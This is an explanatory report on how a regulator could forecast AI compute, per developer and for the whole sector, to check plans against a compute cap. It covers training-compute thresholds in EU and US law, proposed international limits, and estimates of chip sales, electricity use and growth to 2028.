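# Forecasting AI compute by developer and for the whole sector: how a regulator can check plans against a cap

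## What the regulator has to check, and what the law asks for now

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. Few companies make these chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so a regulator can measure compute more easily than algorithms or talent. A regulator that wants to cap total compute has to forecast that total. It can ask every developer for its plans and add them up (a bottom-up forecast), or estimate the sector's total from chip sales, investment or electricity supply (a top-down forecast).

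Suppose the regulator sets a sector cap of 12 million H100-equivalents (H100e) on the compute of all developers together, and a developer limit of 3 million H100e on any single company. One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and the unit lets the regulator add up different kinds of chips. Five developers then file their plans for the coming year, and each plans to have 2.8 million H100e. Every plan is lawful, but together they total 14 million H100e, which is 2 million over the sector cap.

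This can happen even when every plan is honest and exact. Five developers at the limit of 3 million would total 15 million, so the two rules are compatible only while there are four developers or fewer. Lowering the limit to 2.4 million would make the rules compatible for five developers, but not for six. We call it the aggregation paradox when each plan is believable or lawful on its own but the sum is impossible or forbidden. Real plans are even harder to add up, since two companies may count the same chips and some data centres never open.

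The numbers in the example are invented, but their scale is realistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares ways to enforce international AI agreements, cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

### Capacity, work and electricity

"Compute" can mean either capacity or work, and a plan that does not specify which is close to useless. Capacity is how fast a set of chips could compute at a given moment, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP per second). Work is how much computing the chips have done over a period, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Similarly, a power station's capacity is measured in gigawatts, and the electricity it delivers is measured in gigawatt-hours.

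Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the step from one to the other with an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Its capacity is 312 trillion FLOP per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so in a week it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is a simplification, as they acknowledge. It assumes that the chip runs at its advertised peak the whole time, and no chip does, because it spends part of each second waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The usable formula therefore has a fourth term:

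**work = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. A training run might use 20,000 H100s for 90 days. One H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format, so the cluster has a peak of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, it delivers 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation it would use 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50 percent 7.8 × 10²⁵. The highest of these totals is about two-thirds more than the lowest, so someone who knows the exact number of chips and the dates can still be far off about the compute used.

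A chip's peak FLOP per second depends on the number format. An H100 computes roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches format can roughly double its peak figure without buying any chips. Counting in H100e avoids some of this confusion if everyone compares chips in the same format. In 16-bit format, an A100 is a little under a third of an H100e.

Developers and utilities often announce plans in gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of 10,000 H100e needs roughly 10 megawatts, or about one gigawatt per million H100e. At that rate, the imaginary cap of 12 million H100e corresponds to 12 gigawatts. But newer chips do more computing per watt, so a gigawatt of them provides more H100e than a gigawatt of H100s. A regulator that receives a plan in gigawatts therefore has to ask which chips the facility will use.

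The regulator also has to establish whose compute it is. A cloud company may own a chip that an AI developer rents, and the developer may use that chip to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Ownership is easier to establish from outside than use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counted to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. But a list of owners does not show who used the chips last month, or for what. A rule that limits only what a company owns does not limit how much compute a developer can rent. If a rule covers use, the regulator needs rental contracts as well as sales records, and those contracts can be transferred within a week.

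### Threshold, developer limit and sector cap

Nearly all existing law on AI compute sets thresholds, which are amounts of compute above which legal duties apply to a model or the company behind it. A threshold doesn't limit total compute or the number of models that may cross it. To apply a threshold per model, the regulator has to forecast which developers will start a training run large enough to cross it, how many chips each run will use, and how long it will last. The regulator can ignore runs that are clearly too small.

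The formula shows that a threshold for individual runs gives a regulator little information about total compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American laws and bills, takes about 2.9 million H100s for one day at 40 percent utilisation. The developer in the example, with 2.8 million H100e, could in theory do that much work in just over a day, and about 350 times over in a year. In practice, keeping that many chips busy on one model would be much harder than keeping 20,000 busy. The developer could also split all of that work into runs just below the threshold and have no obligations to the regulator.

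A developer limit restricts one company's compute, either to an absolute amount or to a share of what the company has. To check it, the regulator needs to know the company's total capacity or the total computation it does over the period. Either total has to include research, training and serving customers, on both rented and owned chips. The regulator also has to define what counts as a single company, since a developer could otherwise avoid the limit by putting a second cluster in a subsidiary.

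The sector cap is the hardest to check because the regulator has to forecast every company's compute, including companies that filed no plan and companies that do not exist yet, and count each chip only once. A late entrant or an error in one large plan can push the total over the cap even if all the other forecasts were right. With a threshold for individual developers, an error about one developer does not affect the results for the others.

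### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest training threshold of the laws and bills described here. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to Heim and Koessler, the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Under Article 52, the provider must give notice within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A developer that has reserved 20,000 H100s for 90 days can do the multiplication above before the run begins, so it may have to notify the Commission about a model that does not exist yet. The notice covers only that model and gives the Commission no figure for the developer's other runs or for the chips it uses to serve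 customers.

The United States once required reports closer to what a compute forecaster would want. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its learned numbers) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, had to report it and its location. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on their plans for the following six months. President Donald Trump revoked the order, and with it the duty to report planned runs, on 20 January 2025, before the department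 had finalised the rule.

American states have since moved ahead of the federal government, with a different emphasis. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in effect since January 2026 and also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Large developers have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules. Neither of these two main duties requires developers to tell the state how much compute they have or expect to have. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply a revenue test only to the category of "large frontier developers", so a company with no income can still be a frontier developer if it trains a big enough model, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The RAISE Act takes effect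 in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations for advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. The proposals differ widely in what they would let the regulator do about compute.

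The oldest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful answers) or other substantial modification. The bill classes a developer as "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so planning to train one is not enough.

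These details may change. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws survive, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three and say it sets no binding federal safety standards.

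Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. That may be the right time to intervene for public safety, but it is late for controlling compute, because the developer has already used the compute to train the model.

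The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a limit on compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and keep to bounds on how fast their capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues read this mainly as a power to stop fully automated AI research. But compute is an input to development, so CAISI could probably use the same wording to limit a developer's compute in H100e or FLOP. Each bound would apply to one company, so unless CAISI kept its own forecast of the total, it could approve five bounds of 2.8 million H100e each and reach the 14 million in the opening example. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately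 receive emergency powers to halt work.

None of these laws contains a sector cap, and neither do the three bills as Hashim and colleagues describe them. A regulator therefore has no working precedent in EU, US federal or California law, though some national law elsewhere might contain one.

### Limits in proposed international agreements

Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter rules at the international level. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Those four, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on verification methods and do not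 specify a level. The conversions to H100e in the table below use the 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Processing speed banned above | Processing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
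| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100e) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100e) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100e) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100e) |

The compute thresholds for the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The example run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. Under Scher and colleagues' limit, the same 20,000 H100s would have to stop after about 35 hours. Their proposal would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, regardless of how much compute it takes.

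These are all limits on a single activity or on processing speed, and the comparison has no row for a sector total. The closest measure is a cap on chip production, which Koopmanschap and Barten find in the proposals by Al Ramiah and by Scher and colleagues. A production cap limits how many chips are added each year but doesn't affect the existing stock. If the world has 20 million chips and factories may make 3 million more, next year's total is at most 23 million, minus any that have worn out. The cap simplifies the regulator's forecast, because a few factories are easier to monitor than many developers. But it doesn't control who gets the chips, and it cannot reduce the total by itself.

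A low limit also gives the regulator more parties to track. If monitoring started at 16 H100s, as Scher and colleagues propose, the regulator would have to know about small companies and university laboratories as well as the largest developers. A forecast built from five corporate plans would miss most of the parties the rule would cover.

### Do compute thresholds miss capable models?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that any threshold will have to fall over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with far less. These models include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic Says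 Most of This Year's Claude Models Were Trained Below 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), he said that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, and that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models need, which matters for forecasts based on published estimates. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described training compute as growing about fourfold a year since 2010. A regulator that extended that trend by two years would have expected runs sixteen times as large, and would probably have misjudged whether several of these models exceeded 10²⁶. It could not have corrected its forecast from public sources, because laboratories normally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish conceded that publishing them has a downside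 for Anthropic.

He therefore objects to the law, because a rule based only on whether a run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP will fail to cover some strong models. He said an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, escaped regulation for this reason. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single runs.

Heim and Koessler had answered this type of objection before McCandlish raised his. They describe compute as a crude proxy for danger, not a measure of it. They recommend using a threshold only as an initial filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, with evaluations of the model then determining what the developer must do. Compute suits the first step because a developer can calculate it easily and before training starts. Capability tests track risk better, but they can't be run until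 there is a model to test.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the second step can release them. It is a weaker answer to McCandlish, because a model that falls below the threshold never reaches the second step. The remaining option is to move the threshold, and the two sides are closer on this than they seem. Heim and Koessler name improving algorithms as a reason to lower it over time. They also name reasons to raise it, including the burden on smaller companies as computing becomes cheaper and evidence that models above the threshold are less risky than regulators feared. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models, the level the EU already uses. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because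 he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the new regulator raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so an official who accepted McCandlish's evidence would need Congress to change the law.

Researchers and lawmakers also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, the large first run in which a model learns from a mass of data. Later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. Downstream developers also fine-tune models so often that measuring it would be impractical. A recital in the EU Act suggests counting later training too, as the FRONTIER Act would.

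Evidence published in December 2026 favours the wider count. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that the industry adopt pre-training loss as a common speed limit. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training run, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, responded by comparing OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic Responds to OpenAI's "AI Speed Limit" Initiative* (2026). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (about 0.904 for the first two and 0.902 for o3), but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

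Kaplan attributes such gaps to large-scale reinforcement learning after the first run. His figures measure loss, not FLOP, so a reader cannot tell from them how much compute the later training used. They still undermine the assumption that a regulator can leave that compute out, which was reasonable in 2024, when it was a small addition.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for a developer limit or a sector cap, because every chip counts whether it is pre-training a model, rewarding it for correct answers or serving customers. Better algorithms are still a problem, because they get more capability from each H100e, so a cap that stays at 12 million would permit more capability every year. McCandlish's disclosure also suggests that a regulator should look beyond individual models. At 40 percent utilisation, a developer with a million H100e needs about three days to do 10²⁶ FLOP of work. If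 most of its models take less than that, the final training runs can account for only a small part of what its chips do in a year, and the regulator won't learn about the rest from notices about individual models.

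## Forecasting the compute of the whole sector

A regulator can base a top-down forecast on the chip makers' accounts. Several chip makers publish enough about their revenue for an outsider to estimate roughly how many chips they sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a detailed public attempt, which starts with each chip maker's revenue and ends with a total in H100e. Adding expected sales to that total gives a forecast.

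### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells about two-thirds of new AI compute, and its sales are also the easiest to estimate. Every quarter it reports revenue from "compute" products for data centres, separately from the networking equipment that connects them. This revenue came to $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and to $111.0 billion in just the next three quarters. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of it is hardware. It then splits the revenue among chip models, mostly from what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by an estimated price:

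**chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share of revenue ÷ average price**

At Epoch AI's price range for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, $10 billion of H100 revenue that year would correspond to about 310,000 to 400,000 chips. The price is uncertain because large customers get discounts and because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other parts raise the revenue per chip.

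Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given outsiders one good chance to test the result. He disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The errors almost cancel in the total number of chips (6.84 million against 7 million) but not in H100e, because a Blackwell chip counts for more than twice as much as an H100.

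Estimates for the other makers involve more guesswork. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so they have no market price. Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, about $20 billion in 2025, and estimates that roughly $12 billion of it came from Google's TPUs. To estimate the price of a TPU, it adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60 percent of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI estimates a price of $12,000 for the newest TPU in the 2025 data, while one research firm had estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips.

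Such estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, from analysts' reports and evidence about large data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose totals for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. It favours the higher figure because that analysis is the most detailed.

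The next step is to convert all these chips into H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so a million of the newest Google TPUs in its data count as 2.3 million H100e. The earlier conversions to H100e used the 16-bit peak, but the choice rarely changes the ratio between two chips. Press reports often misleadingly call the result a number of "chips". Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that 3.4 million Blackwell chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

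Finally, Epoch AI adds up the chipmakers' figures. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, shows 2.96 million H100e from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei, or about 4.5 million in total. Shipments since 2022 total about 20 million H100e.

This total leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's AI chips and those of several start-ups. Epoch AI thinks these probably make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. That could still be close to 2 million H100e, as much as the excess over the cap in the opening example. Most of the 90 percent ranges for a single chip type in a single quarter extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the middle estimate.

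### From chips sold to chips running

A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse, or in a building without power. To estimate how much compute is running, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the total sold by an earlier date. If chips take one quarter to come into use, the compute running at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100e, the total chipmakers had sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million, the total sold by the end of June.

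There is little evidence on the length of the delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. But Nvidia can book a sale well before installation begins, for example when it sells chips to a manufacturer that still has to build them into servers. A short installation time therefore does not rule out a delay of two quarters.

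The delay before chips are switched on matters because the sector is growing quickly. The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two quarters of sales made up 40 percent of everything ever sold. If the imaginary cap of 12 million H100e applied to running compute, the sector would have been exactly at the cap at the end of 2025 under the longer delay and 4 million over it under the shorter one. Even under the longer delay, the regulator would have needed to act before running compute reached the cap, because another 8 million H100e would already have left the factories, and their owners would expect to switch them on by the middle of 2026.

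Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have broken down or been retired. This makes little difference while most of the stock is less than two years old. But under a cap that held the total steady, the stock would age, and the regulator would need to count retirements because they would determine how many new chips could be added.

### Extending the trend to 2028

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the chips sold in a quarter have 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier. At that rate, the computing power sold doubles every nine months, growing about 26 percent each quarter. Starting from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, it would reach about 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million in the four quarters of 2026. The first row of the table gives Epoch AI's own estimates, and the later rows apply its growth rate to 2028.

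| End of year | Sold so far (million H100e) | Running, one-quarter delay | Running, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 2026 | 53 | 42 | 33 |
| 2027 | 136 | 108 | 85 |
| 2028 | 342 | 272 | 216 |

The sum can already be checked against growth through the first half of 2026. It gives about 33 million H100e sold by the end of June. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and applying that growth to 12 million gives about 31 million.

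The most widely read forecast is lower than the table's second column. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues from the second half of 2026, uses Epoch AI's figures to project about 200 million H100e by the end of 2028, ten times the current level. It starts from 20 million and doubles that roughly every nine months. However, 20 million is the figure for chips sold by the end of 2025, and three years of nine-month doublings from then would give a 16-fold increase, to 320 million. The delay between sale and operation probably explains the difference. The article describes chips already in data centres, and if the delay is two quarters, the 20 million sold by December 2025 were running by June 2026. Two and a half years of doubling from there gives about 200 million, close to the 216 million in the last column.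 The article's forecast is therefore probably for running compute, and the number sold by the end of 2028 would be far higher.

All of these figures assume that growth stays at its recent rate, which is already lower than in 2023, when new compute grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Shipments vary more for a single chipmaker than for the whole sector. For example, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If new compute only doubled each year from 2026, the running total at the end of 2028 under the longer delay would be about 150 million H100e instead of 216 million.

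### Checking against money and electricity

The regulator can also estimate how fast new compute is growing by multiplying the growth in spending on chips by the growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has bought 49 percent more computing power each year since 2023, and capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70 percent a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives growth of about 2.5 times a year, the same rate as in the chip sales data. This is only partial confirmation, because Epoch AI's figure for computing power per dollar also relies on estimates of chip prices. The spending figures are independent, since they come from the buyers' accounts rather than the sellers'.

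Satariano and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will together spend about $750 billion on data centres, chips and other AI infrastructure in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025. That is enough to sustain the trend this year. Sustaining it until 2028 would take about $2.1 trillion in that year, if computing power per dollar improves at the same pace. According to a June 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, these companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings.

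The market research firm IDC expects much slower growth, from $318 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2025 to more than $1 trillion by 2029. IDC evidently counts a narrower set of things than Goldman Sachs, so only the growth rates are comparable. Reaching $1 trillion in 2029 requires growth of about 33 percent a year. With the same improvement in chips, new compute would only double each year, as in the slower case above. A regulator that trusted the investment forecasts more than the sales trend would therefore plan for a total closer to 150 million running H100e at the end of 2028 than to 216 million.

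Electricity is a looser check on the chip count. Each chip has a rated maximum power, and a data centre draws roughly twice the total for its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need power too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which presented the first version of the data, counted more than 15 million H100e, which would draw over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, or over 20 gigawatts with overheads. In July 2026 Epoch AI described AI's worldwide draw as tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the consumption of all data centres, including those not used for AI, at 64 gigawatts in 2025. The power implied by the chip count fits within that total, but so would the power for twice as many chips.

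Electricity could matter more for the forecast. SemiAnalysis expects the 64 gigawatts to quadruple by the end of 2030, and steady growth at that pace would bring it to just over 147 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Running 216 million H100e on that supply would take about 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt, twice the figure implied by Epoch AI's first count, even if data centres ran nothing else. Such a gain is possible. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI tripled its data centre power and roughly quadrupled its computing power, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third each year. Three more years at that rate would more than double the number of H100e per gigawatt. The electricity forecast therefore doesn't rule out the higher projection, but it leaves little room for delays in new chips or power stations.

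### The unit changes the growth rate

On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *AI chips* that the total peak speed of all AI chips sold, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, and they need more from a chip than raw speed.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. It assumes that the model already holds 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier work in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. A chip with too little memory or slow connections to neighbouring chips scores badly even if it multiplies quickly. On this measure one GB300, a Blackwell chip, is worth eight H200s, the improved version of the H100. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за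 год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the index and estimates that total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of the world's capacity for agents, but only 50 percent of its peak 8-bit speed.

Suppose the regulator caps the sector at 12 million H100e, in the usual 8-bit units, and the sector is at the cap with this mid-2026 mix of chips. If companies then replace all their other chips with an equal H100e of Blackwell chips, the sector stays at the cap but can run 46 percent more agents (73 divided by 50). A cap in gigawatts would have the same problem, since newer chips do more per watt. A cap on the number of chips would be worse. In the quarter when Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in H100e, the number of chips shipped grew by only about 65 percent.

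Writing the cap in units of agent capacity would solve this problem but create others. The index covers only one kind of work, so a chip that is excellent for training but short of memory would count for little. It also leaves out software. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. Capability also depends on how the chips are arranged. In *disaggregated* serving, one group of chips handles the part of a request that needs fast calculation and another handles the part that needs memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this gets more use out of the hardware without changing its peak speed, so the same chips can provide quite different capability in two data centres.

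Peak 8-bit operations are probably still the better legal unit, because a regulator can read them off a chip's specification without anyone having to agree on a typical task. But the regulator should also forecast agent capacity, and lower the cap if it wants to hold that capacity steady. The pace at which it would have to lower the cap will vary. Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly, by a factor of about 2.2 from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, after a factor of eight from the H200 to the GB300.

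### From total compute to a number of regulated models

A regulator can also use a forecast of the total to estimate how many models will cross a legal threshold, and so how many staff it will need. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast these counts to 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

The forecast first projects all the compute used for AI. It combines two estimates of annual growth, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from the historical record of training runs. The first estimate gets three times the weight of the second, which makes the average 4.1-fold. The forecast then assigns 40 percent of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and to serving users.

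The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 the models in their data used a total of 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10²⁵. About 90 percent of the total went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, and most of the rest to models between ten and a hundred times smaller. This pattern was fairly stable from 2017 to 2023, so they assume it continues. They let the largest model take between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute, draw models at random until each size class has used up its share, and repeat this 1,000 times.

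| Models released by the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90 percent range) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell inside the 90 percent range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They warn that their database lists only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

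If the law instead used a relative threshold, covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A steady number suits a regulator with a fixed budget, but models would drop out of regulation merely because someone else had trained a bigger one.

In April 2025 the public count was about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 above 10²⁶. A count for December 2026 would be partly guesswork, since Epoch AI has only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025. The forecast's growth assumption has held up reasonably well. The source of the 3.4-fold figure combined 2.25-fold growth in the stock of compute with a rising share of it in use, and the stock has since grown faster. The assumption that large training runs increase with total compute is less reliable. McCandlish's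 statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that a company's compute can grow quickly without a matching rise in the number of models above that threshold. If other developers are doing the same, the forecast of 24 such models by the end of 2026 is too high.

### What sales figures leave out

The sector forecast depends on few sources, and developers control hardly any of them. A developer that exaggerates its plans to get a larger allowance, or hides a data centre, doesn't change Nvidia's reported revenue. Even smuggled chips count towards the world total, because somebody first bought them from the maker.

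Saying where that chip went is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include both and arrived at about 2.8 million. A second analyst, working separately, started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and reached nearly the same number. The match is encouraging but weak evidence. ChinaTalk explains that the second analyst calculated a need for about 558,000 H100e and then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 percent 1.9 million.

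A regulator also can't learn from sales figures what the chips are used for. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together had less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller language model companies, openly available models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. With 16 million H100e running, a cap of 12 million on all AI compute would have forced the sector to switch off a quarter of its compute, while the same cap on those five developers combined would have let them grow by at least half.

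## Forecasting the compute of one developer

Chip sales do not show which developer uses the chips, so a regulator has to forecast a single developer's compute from its data centre power capacity, cloud spending, sites, contracts, securities filings and plans. The available evidence differs for each of the largest developers, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the most detailed public source, uses a separate model for each of five American companies.

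### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is one of the easier developers to forecast because it published its total power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Before converting these figures into chips, Epoch AI has to decide whether they refer to IT power or facility power. IT power is the most that the computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other losses, and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the figures would imply surprisingly few chips if they referred to facility power.

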